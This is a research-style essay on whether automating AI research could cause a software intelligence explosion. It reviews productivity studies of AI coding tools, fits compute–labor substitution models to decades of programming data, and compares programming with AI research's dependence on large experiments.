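Records of human teams cannot show how much coordination overhead AI workers would have, but the causes of each kind of overhead suggest which kinds would remain. Training would largely disappear if a company could copy an AI system that already knew the project. Dividing the work would still be difficult because the parts of a project depend on one another.

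AI workers could communicate faster than people, but communicating would use computing power. If every worker read a report from every other, a hundred times as many workers would do about 10,000 times as much reading. With a fixed amount of hardware, this would leave less computing power for research. A company could reduce the reading by dividing the workers into teams that exchange only summaries, but some workers would then miss results that mattered to them.

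Duplication could be worse among AI systems than among people, because copies of the same system have the same knowledge and may think of the same experiments. A coordinator could assign them different ideas, but the later ideas would probably be less promising.

Making each worker faster avoids some of the penalty for adding workers. Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labor combines 30 times as many workers with thinking that is 30 times as fast. With a penalty of λ = 0.6, the effective increase would be only 59-fold if the penalty applied to all of it, but 231-fold if it applied only to the number of workers. However, workers who think 30 times as fast would spend much more of their time waiting for experiments unless those finished sooner.

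## Trials and field data on AI coding tools

Faster computers and better languages helped programmers carry out their ideas, but programmers still had to do the thinking. AI coding tools now do some of that thinking, so cognitive labor has become abundant for the first time in the history of programming. If the labor-shortage reading is right, output should rise steeply. So far, programmers with AI write many times more code than before but release only modestly more software.

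### Randomized trials

Early AI assistants, of which GitHub Copilot is the best known, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes the main Copilot trials. In a laboratory experiment, developers with Copilot were about 56% more productive at writing a small web server. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

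In early 2025, METR tested AI tools with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects well, so AI may have been less useful to them than it would be to newcomers.

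That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools improved quickly. Even at the time, the choice of tasks may have affected it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI.

This problem became much worse in METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing:

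- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals.
- Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some did not finish tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.
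- Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing developers and tasks, and estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to err on the high side. This figure depends on guesses about the missing tasks, which nobody observed.

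Giving everyone the same task avoids some of these problems. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then extended their program without an agent. The agent users did only slightly better on this task overall, and they did worse than chatbot users whose first programs were equally good.

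The students spent less than an hour on the first task, and the agent used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. A newer agent might have written the extension too, if the rules had allowed it. The loss of understanding still matters when a person has to check the code or decide how to change it.

### From lines of code to releases

Data from ordinary work cover many more people than the trials do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of tool use for more than 100,000 developers. It compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Asynchronous agents, from May 2025, take a whole task and return a pull request.

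Developers were not randomly assigned these tools, and they often try a new tool when they are busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people whose own AI use went undetected. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, by which time the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

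The method was tested on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with about 23% more commits (saved sets of changes). Busy periods and enthusiasm for new tools could therefore explain part of the gain from AI, but not most of the 109% rise in commits with synchronous agents.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three combined |
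|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 times |

The table therefore shows a 17-fold increase in code but only 30% more releases. The last column adds up the separate effects, although the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Agents also tend to write wordier code, which inflates the top row, but wordier code would not explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

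The figures for releases are the least certain. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave those developers out. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and by close to zero among users of the two other agents. The averages give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total output must therefore have grown by a smaller percentage than the averages.

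More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but people did not use each month's new apps any more than before on iPhones, on Android or in the Chrome browser. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Bessen's national series is also consistent with a modest gain in finished software, with output per developer growing by 6% a year after 2022.

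### The elasticity between stages

Demirer and colleagues use a CES function to describe how a gain at one stage carries over to the next. To produce a pull request, for example, a developer needs commits from the previous stage and effort to combine and check them. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G and effort at the next stage stays the same, then:

growth at the next stage = [θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

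Here θ is the output elasticity of the material from the previous stage. Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which means ρ = −3. At these values, code and the human effort that turns it into a product are strong complements, much more so than labor and capital in manufacturing.

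With these values, unlimited output at one stage can raise output at the next by at most 59%. Applied five times, from lines of code to releases, the formula predicts that the 3.3-fold increase in code from autocomplete would yield 9.1% more releases, and that an infinite amount of code would yield 9.5% more.

This estimate of σ is rough because it comes from fitting two parameters to five numbers and assumes that every stage works the same way. It also assumes that people put as much effort into the later stages as before, although developers who save time writing code could spend more time on review. The steep drop between lines and files strongly affects the estimate, so if the line counts are inflated, the true σ is higher. Demirer and colleagues call the result suggestive.

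With synchronous agents, files, commits and pull requests rose about three times as much as the formula predicts from the extra code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents helping with the later stages directly, for instance by summarizing changes for a reviewer. As AI takes over more stages, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

### Review and integration

At many companies, a colleague has to approve each pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The paper compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same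 months. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling is due to company-wide trends that may or may not stem from AI.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for the decline in human review, and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

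Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

New code also has to fit existing code. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

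The gains at Microsoft were smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who adopted command-line agents in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had autocomplete and other AI tools, so the estimate covers only the additional gain from the agents.

Comparisons between particular tools are much less reliable. A study at Microsoft found that engineers gained more from GitHub's agent than from Claude Code, but Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three of the study's researchers. Demirer and colleagues found the opposite among developers on GitHub. In both studies, different kinds of developers may have chosen different tools.

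### Deciding what to build and vouching for it

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that even perfect code generation would leave much of the job undone. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has compressed the middle layer, which is designing and writing the code. People still have to decide what to build, verify the result and answer for it. This work requires a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers.

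Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. By the share-of-work formula, eliminating coding would make them only 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the job had already changed before AI arrived. In DeLong's account, which is not based on measurements, a programmer in 1995 mostly translated a well-specified need into code, while a developer in 2025 also runs the finished system and is called when it fails.

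Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over some decisions. They argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, that decision stops being a source of competitive advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Today's AI is too unreliable for a company to ship important software without checking it. If AI became reliable enough, societies could still use laws and norms to keep people accountable.

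This argument is partly about what AI cannot do and partly about what people should not let it do. Companies may make different choices about the second. For example, the company with the doubling target was already letting about a third of its pull requests through without human review. Handing a decision to AI could also let all companies produce more software, even if that decision no longer gives any of them an edge.

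The evidence is better for the claim that choosing what to build limits the value of making code easier to produce. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a quarter of respondents described using agents for tasks they would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. When asked what the week's tasks had produced, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. Some of that work may prove useful later, but developers had presumably put it off because other work mattered more.

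### Rewriting existing programs

AI did much more on a project where the team had already made the main decisions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026), by Bun's creator, describes moving about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Tate's figures imply that defense programmers in 2006 each wrote about 1,100 lines a year, so writing that much code would have taken them nearly 500 years of labor. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because those programmers also had to work out what their software should do.

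Developers rewriting a program can answer most questions about how the new version should behave by giving it and the old version the same input and comparing the results. Bun also had a large set of automated tests written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, rather than in Zig, so the same tests worked on the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor, since agents could change the code, run the tests and try again without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems and having Claude adjust the process that produced them.

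Tests cannot catch errors in behavior they do not cover, and nobody could review a rewrite of this size line by line. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a Claude model that was not yet public, so few companies would have had the same help.

Brooks would have called most of this work accidental, because the design already existed. The rewrite is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding is hard to automate, but it weakens the claim that people must verify the work. When there are thorough tests and a working program to compare against, a computer can do much of the checking, and one person can supervise a very large job.

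### Why these data say little about compute

Human attention was the scarce input in these studies, since it is needed to review changes, fit them into existing systems and decide what to build. Compute was easy to get. The company with the doubling target put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. From July 2025 to April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold, but $856 a month is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

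None of these studies observed developers working with a fixed stock of chips, where a company could increase its use of AI twentyfold only by taking computing power away from something else. The studies also did not vary the computing power available for tests while holding the amount of AI labor constant, which is necessary to estimate how well one replaces the other. The σ of 0.25 describes how code combines with human effort at the next stage, so it cannot be used as the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and research compute.

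## Fitting the substitution formula to the programming record

The older programming record seems a natural place to look for the value of ρ, because it covers decades in which computing power per programmer grew by orders of magnitude. Studies of AI coding tools cover only a few years, during which developers had about as much computing power as they wanted. The illustrative example below uses rounded growth rates and is not a published estimate.

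In the example, output per programmer grows 4% a year for 30 years, as in the estimates Tate cites. Computing per programmer grows 45% a year, the middle of Larus's range for processor performance. By the end, each programmer produces 3.2 times as much and has about 69,000 times as much computing.

### Many values of ρ fit the same history

Suppose the extra computing caused all of the growth. Its output elasticity is then the ratio of two logarithms:

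ln(3.24) / ln(69,000) = 1.18 / 11.15 ≈ 0.106

With this elasticity, doubling a programmer's computing raises output by about 8%. If the other changes of those decades, such as better languages, helped programmers on balance, this figure is an upper bound. It could be too low if harder assignments held measured output down. Multiplying the largest experimental effects together gave a generous 13-fold gain, which would put the elasticity at 0.23.

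A Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.106 on computing reproduces the example exactly. So does a CES function that starts with equal weights on computing and labor. With labor fixed at 1, it has to satisfy:

[0.5 × 69,000^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ) = 3.24

The solution is a ρ of about −0.59, or a σ of about 0.63. With these values, the CES formula implies that even unlimited computing could raise output only 3.25-fold, and that programmers have already had nearly all of that gain, whereas in the Cobb–Douglas version more computing always raises output a little.

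The equal weights are an assumption, and other starting weights fit just as well because the history gives only one equation for the function's two unknowns. The same growth totals imply a σ of 0.87 if α is 0.2, and a σ of 1.15 if α is 0.05, which makes computing and labor substitutes. It would therefore be a mistake to use the −0.59 as evidence against the range of −0.2 to 0 that Tom Davidson of Forethought considers most likely for AI research.

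The two versions of the formula also differ in the timing of growth. The Cobb–Douglas version raises output by 48% in every decade. The CES version with equal weights raises it 2.7-fold in the first decade, by 17% in the second and by 2% in the third, because computing soon stops being scarce. Measured growth did not slow like that. Estimates for the industry as a whole are close to 4% a year both before 2000 and after 2003, although QSM's index for business systems has been flat since 2000. Steady growth would favor the Cobb–Douglas version if computing were its only cause, but steadily improving tools would produce the same pattern.

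Estimates of the returns to AI research effort have a similar problem. GovAI points out that compute and software improved together in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may be due to more compute. The gains from some software improvements also depend on the amount of training compute. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little.

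### Adding labor to a fixed amount of computing

Automation would increase the other input, labor. Suppose AI multiplies labor by 1,000 while computing stays at its level at the end of the 30 years. Output then rises by a factor of 1,000^0.894, or about 480, in the Cobb–Douglas version, and by a factor of about 875 in the CES version with equal starting weights, even though the CES version has the lower σ.

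If the extra labor arrives at the beginning of the 30 years, when both inputs matter equally in the CES version, output rises only about 3-fold, and no amount of labor could raise it more than 3.25-fold. The value of ρ is the same in both cases, but the amount of computing per worker is different.

If the number of workers rises 1,000-fold at the beginning of the record while computing stays fixed, labor's output elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.02. By the end of the record, each worker has 69,000 times as much computing as at the beginning. The same increase in workers would still leave each with 69 times as much as at the beginning, so labor remains the scarce input and its elasticity falls only from 0.999 to 0.92. Extra labor starts to lose value quickly only when it has used up the spare computing.

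The table repeats the calculation for five functions, all of which fit the 30-year example.

| Weight on computing at the beginning (α) | ρ | σ | Output with 1,000 times the labor, from the beginning | Output with 1,000 times the labor, from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 790 times | 410 times |
| 0.106 | 0 | 1 | 480 times | 480 times |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.87 | 130 times | 600 times |
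| 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.63 | 3.2 times | 875 times |
| 0.8 | −1.37 | 0.42 | 1.2 times | 990 times |

The five predictions differ by a factor of about 2.4 when they start from the end of the period, but by a factor of more than 600 when they start from the beginning. So if computing explains the growth, one can predict fairly well what extra labor would do for programming after decades of cheap computing, without knowing ρ. That prediction favors the labor-shortage reading. But the same history is almost no help in predicting what extra labor would achieve where computing is scarce.

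These large multiples assume that the new workers can do the whole job and that coordinating them takes no effort. Existing AI tools are far from able to do the whole job. Demirer and colleagues found that gains in writing code shrank at each later stage that still needed human effort.

For AI research, a forecaster has to know where companies are between the two extremes. In the CES version with equal starting weights, a 1,000-fold increase in workers can raise output 13-fold if the workers start with 10 times as much computing as at the balanced point. Output can rise about 75-fold if they start with 100 times as much, and about 320-fold if they start with 1,000 times as much.

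The output elasticity of compute indicates the position on this scale. It is 0.5 at the balanced point and close to zero where computing is plentiful. If ρ were −0.59 for AI research too, 1,000 times the labor would speed up progress 3.8-fold with Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.45, and 1.8-fold with the 0.7 implied by the Gemini team member's guess. Both elasticities are rough judgments, but they are far above the near-zero value for programmers with plentiful computing.

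### What spending could reveal

Spending data could narrow down σ, because they show how employers responded when computing became cheaper. If σ is below 1, employers buy more computing as its price falls, but not enough to keep spending on it constant, so computing's share of total spending falls. If σ is above 1, the share rises, and if σ is 1, it stays the same.

Let P be the factor by which computing becomes cheaper relative to labor. For an employer who chooses the cheapest combination of the two:

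change in (spending on computing ÷ spending on labor) = P^(σ − 1)

Suppose P is 69,000. With σ = 0.63, the employer buys about 1,100 times as much computing per programmer, and spending on computing falls by a factor of 62 relative to wages. If computing started at half the budget, it ends at less than 2%. In the Cobb–Douglas version, computing's share would stay at 10.6%, because an input's share of cost equals its output elasticity when employers minimize costs and doubling both inputs doubles output.

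One weakness of the illustration is that its 45% growth rate measures processor speed, not how much computing employers chose to buy for each programmer. By this calculation, an employer with σ = 0.63 would have wanted 1,100 times as much computing per programmer, not the 69,000 times that the growth rate implies. But computers are sold as whole machines, and new ones are faster each year, so many programmers may have received more computing than their employers would have paid for separately.

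A useful test would count only the computing used to develop programs. IBM's 1954 estimate, made to promote FORTRAN, allows this. By that estimate, machine time for debugging was about a third of the total cost once the cost of running the finished program is excluded.

A similar breakdown from decades later would give an estimate of σ. If computing's share had fallen from a third to 10% while P was 69,000, σ would be 0.87. If it had fallen to 1%, σ would be 0.65. This seemingly small difference in budget share matters a great deal for forecasts. With equal weights on the two inputs, the gain from unlimited labor would be capped at about 85-fold if σ were 0.87 and 3.6-fold if it were 0.65.

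Whitfill and Wu apply the same relation between prices and quantities to AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask those companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Boehm's hardware and software budgets

The best-known figures on spending shares for computing in general come from a chart that Barry Boehm published in 1973. It shows software taking over most of the budget between 1955 and 1985. Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) gives an equation that closely matches the curve, with hardware falling from about 84% of spending in 1955 to 25% in 1972 and a projected 10% in 1985.

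The programming record is weaker evidence that σ is below 1 than it first appears. Between 1955 and 1972, spending on hardware fell about 17-fold relative to spending on software. If computing became cheaper relative to labor at 45% a year, P was about 550, which gives a σ of 0.56. The closeness of this estimate to the 0.63 from the CES fit means very little.

One reason is that Boehm drew the curve in the early 1970s, so much of it is a forecast. Boehm's related report gives three examples of actual spending, in which hardware made up about 25% of the total for the Air Force, 33% for NASA and 6–12% for a military command system. The figure for 1955 may come from a 1968 article by Werner Frank. Frank later collected 15 charts from articles that repeated the forecast as if it had already come true. He called it "Myth No. 1" and accepted a share of the blame.

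The forecast did not hold up well. In 1982, Harvey Cragon examined several large computer markets and found that the split of spending between hardware and software was about the same as Boehm's for the early 1970s, even though computing had become much cheaper. By the spending test, a constant split implies a σ of about 1, which conflicts with the value implied by Boehm's curve.

Neither answer is reliable for programming, because the hardware in these budgets mostly ran finished programs. Shape of Code's *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019) explains that Boehm's chart covers custom command-and-control systems that contractors delivered to the Air Force. The Air Force paid for the machines to operate these systems for years. It is unknown how much of the machines' time programmers used to write and test the code.

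The number of installations can change the split between hardware and software costs even if programmers work in exactly the same way. Suppose a program costs $3 million to write and each installation needs a $1 million machine. Hardware is 25% of the total cost with one installation and 97% with 100. Cragon similarly suggested that Boehm's figures describe systems that an organization develops for a single site, or before it buys the rest of the hardware.

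Using overall budgets could bias the estimate of σ in either direction. As computers spread, vendors could sell each program to more customers, which would raise the hardware share and make σ look too high. Customers could also order more complicated software for the same machine, which would lower the hardware share and make σ look too low. Overall budgets therefore cannot replace accounts of what employers spent on their programmers' own computing.

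### Other growth rates

The growth rates in the illustration are uncertain, so the table below shows which results depend on them. Tate tried 8% growth in output per developer instead of 4%, and some of the measured rates are closer to 2%. For computing, the lower 36% rate from test programs multiplies performance about 10,000-fold in 30 years. Clock speed alone rose 1,465-fold in the 32 years that Larus covers. For each combination of growth rates, the table gives the Cobb–Douglas weight on computing that fits, and the ρ that fits with equal starting weights. In the last two columns, labor grows 1,000-fold while computing stays fixed.

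| Growth of output | Growth of computing | Cobb–Douglas weight | ρ with equal weights | Output from the beginning (CES) | Output from the end (Cobb–Douglas / CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (2% a year) | 69,000-fold | 0.05 | −1.17 | 1.8 times | 690 / 990 times |
| 3.2-fold (4% a year) | 69,000-fold | 0.11 | −0.59 | 3.2 times | 480 / 875 times |
| 10-fold (8% a year) | 69,000-fold | 0.21 | −0.28 | 7.3 times | 240 / 455 times |
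| 3.2-fold | 10,000-fold | 0.13 | −0.59 | 3.2 times | 410 / 680 times |
| 3.2-fold | 1,465-fold | 0.16 | −0.58 | 3.2 times | 330 / 370 times |

The gain from the end of the period is at least 240-fold in every row. Only the fitted ρ and the gain from the beginning are sensitive to the growth rate of output, and they are hardly sensitive to that of computing. With equal weights, computing has already raised programmers' output almost as much as it can in all these cases, so the total growth in output almost entirely determines the fitted ρ. Doubling the growth rate of output from 4% to 8% halves the size of ρ and raises σ from 0.63 to 0.78.

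More recent figures suggest that computing did not cause all the growth in programmers' productivity. Output per US developer about doubled from 2003 to 2022, while computation became about 24 times cheaper. If employers kept their real spending on computing per developer constant and computing caused all the growth, its output elasticity was 0.23. That is about twice the 0.106 used in the illustration, which would have produced a rise of only 40%. Something else must have contributed, unless the same proportional increase in computing began to raise output about twice as much.

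### Tools that raise labor's own productivity

Better tools could explain some of the productivity growth. If they make each hour of a programmer's work B times as productive, B × L replaces L in the formula. Suppose B grows by 2% a year, so that tools alone make programmers 1.8 times as productive over the 30 years. That leaves less growth to attribute to computing, so its Cobb–Douglas weight falls from 0.106 to 0.055, and the ρ that fits with equal weights falls from −0.59 to −1.19.

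The reversed experiment gives much the same result as before when computing is plentiful. Having 1,000 times the labor raises output about 680-fold in the Cobb–Douglas version and 990-fold in the CES version. When the two inputs matter equally, the gain in the CES version drops from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold. Giving tools more of the credit therefore strengthens the case that programming was short of labor, but lowers the estimate of how much more labor would raise output if computing were scarce.

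In the extreme case, programmers already had plenty of computing at the start, and tools caused the entire 4% growth. Any negative ρ would then fit the history, including one so low that labor could not replace computing at all. Output would still grow steadily because it would follow the improvement in tools, so the steady growth of programmers' output does not establish that σ is 1.

It is hard to divide the credit between better tools and more computing, since many tools need extra computing. In a small test by Larus, a program that only displays "Hello World" needed about five times as much memory in C# as in the older language C. But C# has features that help programmers work faster and make fewer errors. Those benefits are due partly to the people who designed the language and partly to the cheap memory that made it practical, including memory in customers' machines.

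An experiment could avoid this problem by giving similar teams the same tools and varying the number of programmers and the amount of computing separately. At least some teams would have to be given less computing than they need, because computing grew more abundant for decades and there is almost no evidence about shortages. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that AI research also needs experiments because existing empirical work relies on flawed data and models.

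## How AI research differs from programming

Even a precise value of ρ for programming might not apply to AI research. AI researchers can use far more computing power than programmers can, and the improvements they look for get harder to find. Both differences make a software intelligence explosion less likely than the programming record alone suggests. But better AI software also reduces the resources AI research requires, which makes an explosion more likely.

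### The appetite for computing

A programmer whose builds finish in a second gains almost nothing from a faster computer, but an AI researcher can always use more compute to train a larger model, train it for longer, or repeat a comparison with other settings. Research compute may therefore stay scarce however much a company buys. How much this scarcity matters depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful.

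Sceptics of an explosion say that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. In a discussion of his Forethought note, Davidson defines these as experiments that use 1% as much compute as the largest training run. The number a company can run is then:

E = 100 × (the company's total compute) / (compute for its largest training run)

E is 1,000 if the largest run takes a tenth of the company's compute, and 200 if it takes half. When algorithms improve, companies usually train more capable models with the same compute, which leaves E unchanged. With fixed hardware, the supply of near-frontier experiments would be fixed too.

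Davidson replies that researchers might learn enough from much smaller experiments. He also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms did not improve more slowly.

The world total may be the wrong number, since companies keep many of their results secret. One reader replied that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still afford 500 experiments at 0.1% of that scale, because its research budget has grown too. Davidson thinks the largest runs take up a bigger share of a company's compute than they did in 2015, but is not confident. Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest that OpenAI could still afford such experiments in 2024. Final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute, which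 puts E at 1,000 or more.

If E has changed little, the sceptics' position is easier to defend. Another reader estimated that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor grew by three or four. If total compute and labor were strong complements, compute should now be so plentiful that researchers hardly want more, but they still ask for it. Davidson accepts this objection to the simple formula, but notes that it is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's result also depends on the choice of input. They find that compute and labor are substitutes when they use total compute, but complements when they use near-frontier experiments.

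### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Large experiments would be hard to replace if the best ideas looked unremarkable in small ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, with a small amount of compute but helps a lot with more. They measure each improvement by how much compute it saves at equal performance. From published results, they estimate that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than earlier designs for translation. They estimate that "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each word, reduces compute about sevenfold. In their own tests on small models, three improvements that help at every scale together reduced compute by a factor of about 3.5.

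Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The experiments provide little support for this estimate. As a commenter on Josephson's article points out, the team tested only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention. That technique is designed to save memory when a finished model runs, but the team measured performance in training.

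The same commenter notes that researchers first demonstrated the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10^19 operations each. That is about ten million times fewer than the largest training runs of 2025 used. Researchers can therefore discover an idea in small experiments even if it is most valuable at a large scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the value of an improvement changes with scale. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

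They then extended these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations. At that scale, all the improvements they considered together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. Switching from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the same improvements would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

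This makes it harder to say how fast algorithms are improving. Each tenfold increase in compute makes a transformer's advantage over an LSTM about 2.2 times as large, and training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If a company increased its compute at that rate and trained the same kind of transformer every year, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even if its researchers discovered nothing. This part of measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

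This weakens Davidson's historical argument. Measured progress could have stayed steady because companies were running known algorithms at larger scales, even if a shortage of near-frontier experiments was slowing the discovery of new ones. Checking this would require a count of new discoveries, which the usual efficiency estimates do not provide.

In a 2026 review, Epoch AI takes scale-dependent improvements seriously but doubts the exact numbers. Gundlach and colleagues used less than 10^17 operations for each LSTM, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to get their results for 2023. They also had limited computing power, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

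The review suggests that better training data explains much of the remaining progress. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The review also notes that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. If data is the main source of progress, fixed hardware may be less of a constraint, unless finding better data also takes large experiments.

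On balance, the review's author now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than they did before, and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a similar event.

The two sides still disagree about how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a chosen method will scale is easier than choosing among many untested ones. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

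Josephson suspects that the useful experiments are now mid-sized, using dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. A company with fixed hardware could keep running those, but it could not keep making them larger, so it would lose the chance to discover ideas that work only at scales it has not yet reached.

### Cheaper researchers and cheaper experiments

Programmers write compilers and other tools for themselves, but most software is for other people. A better payroll program, for example, does not make its programmers faster. In AI research, a more efficient model can do some of the research at lower cost, so progress increases the labor available for further progress.

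Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double AI's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. If the efficiency gains didn't add researchers, the same doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress would slow down even though ideas got harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

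The feedback is not always strong enough to keep progress from slowing. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, even though the number of researchers is growing.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, or the same number on more capable models, as companies have tended to do. It can also split the gain between the length of runs and the capability of models. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could cut each run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for more capable models. Shorter runs matter because a training run of several months would otherwise delay each new generation of automated researchers.

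The programming record contains almost none of this feedback, so it probably understates how fast automated AI research could go. It understates the speed most if cheap experiments on models of fixed capability remain informative.
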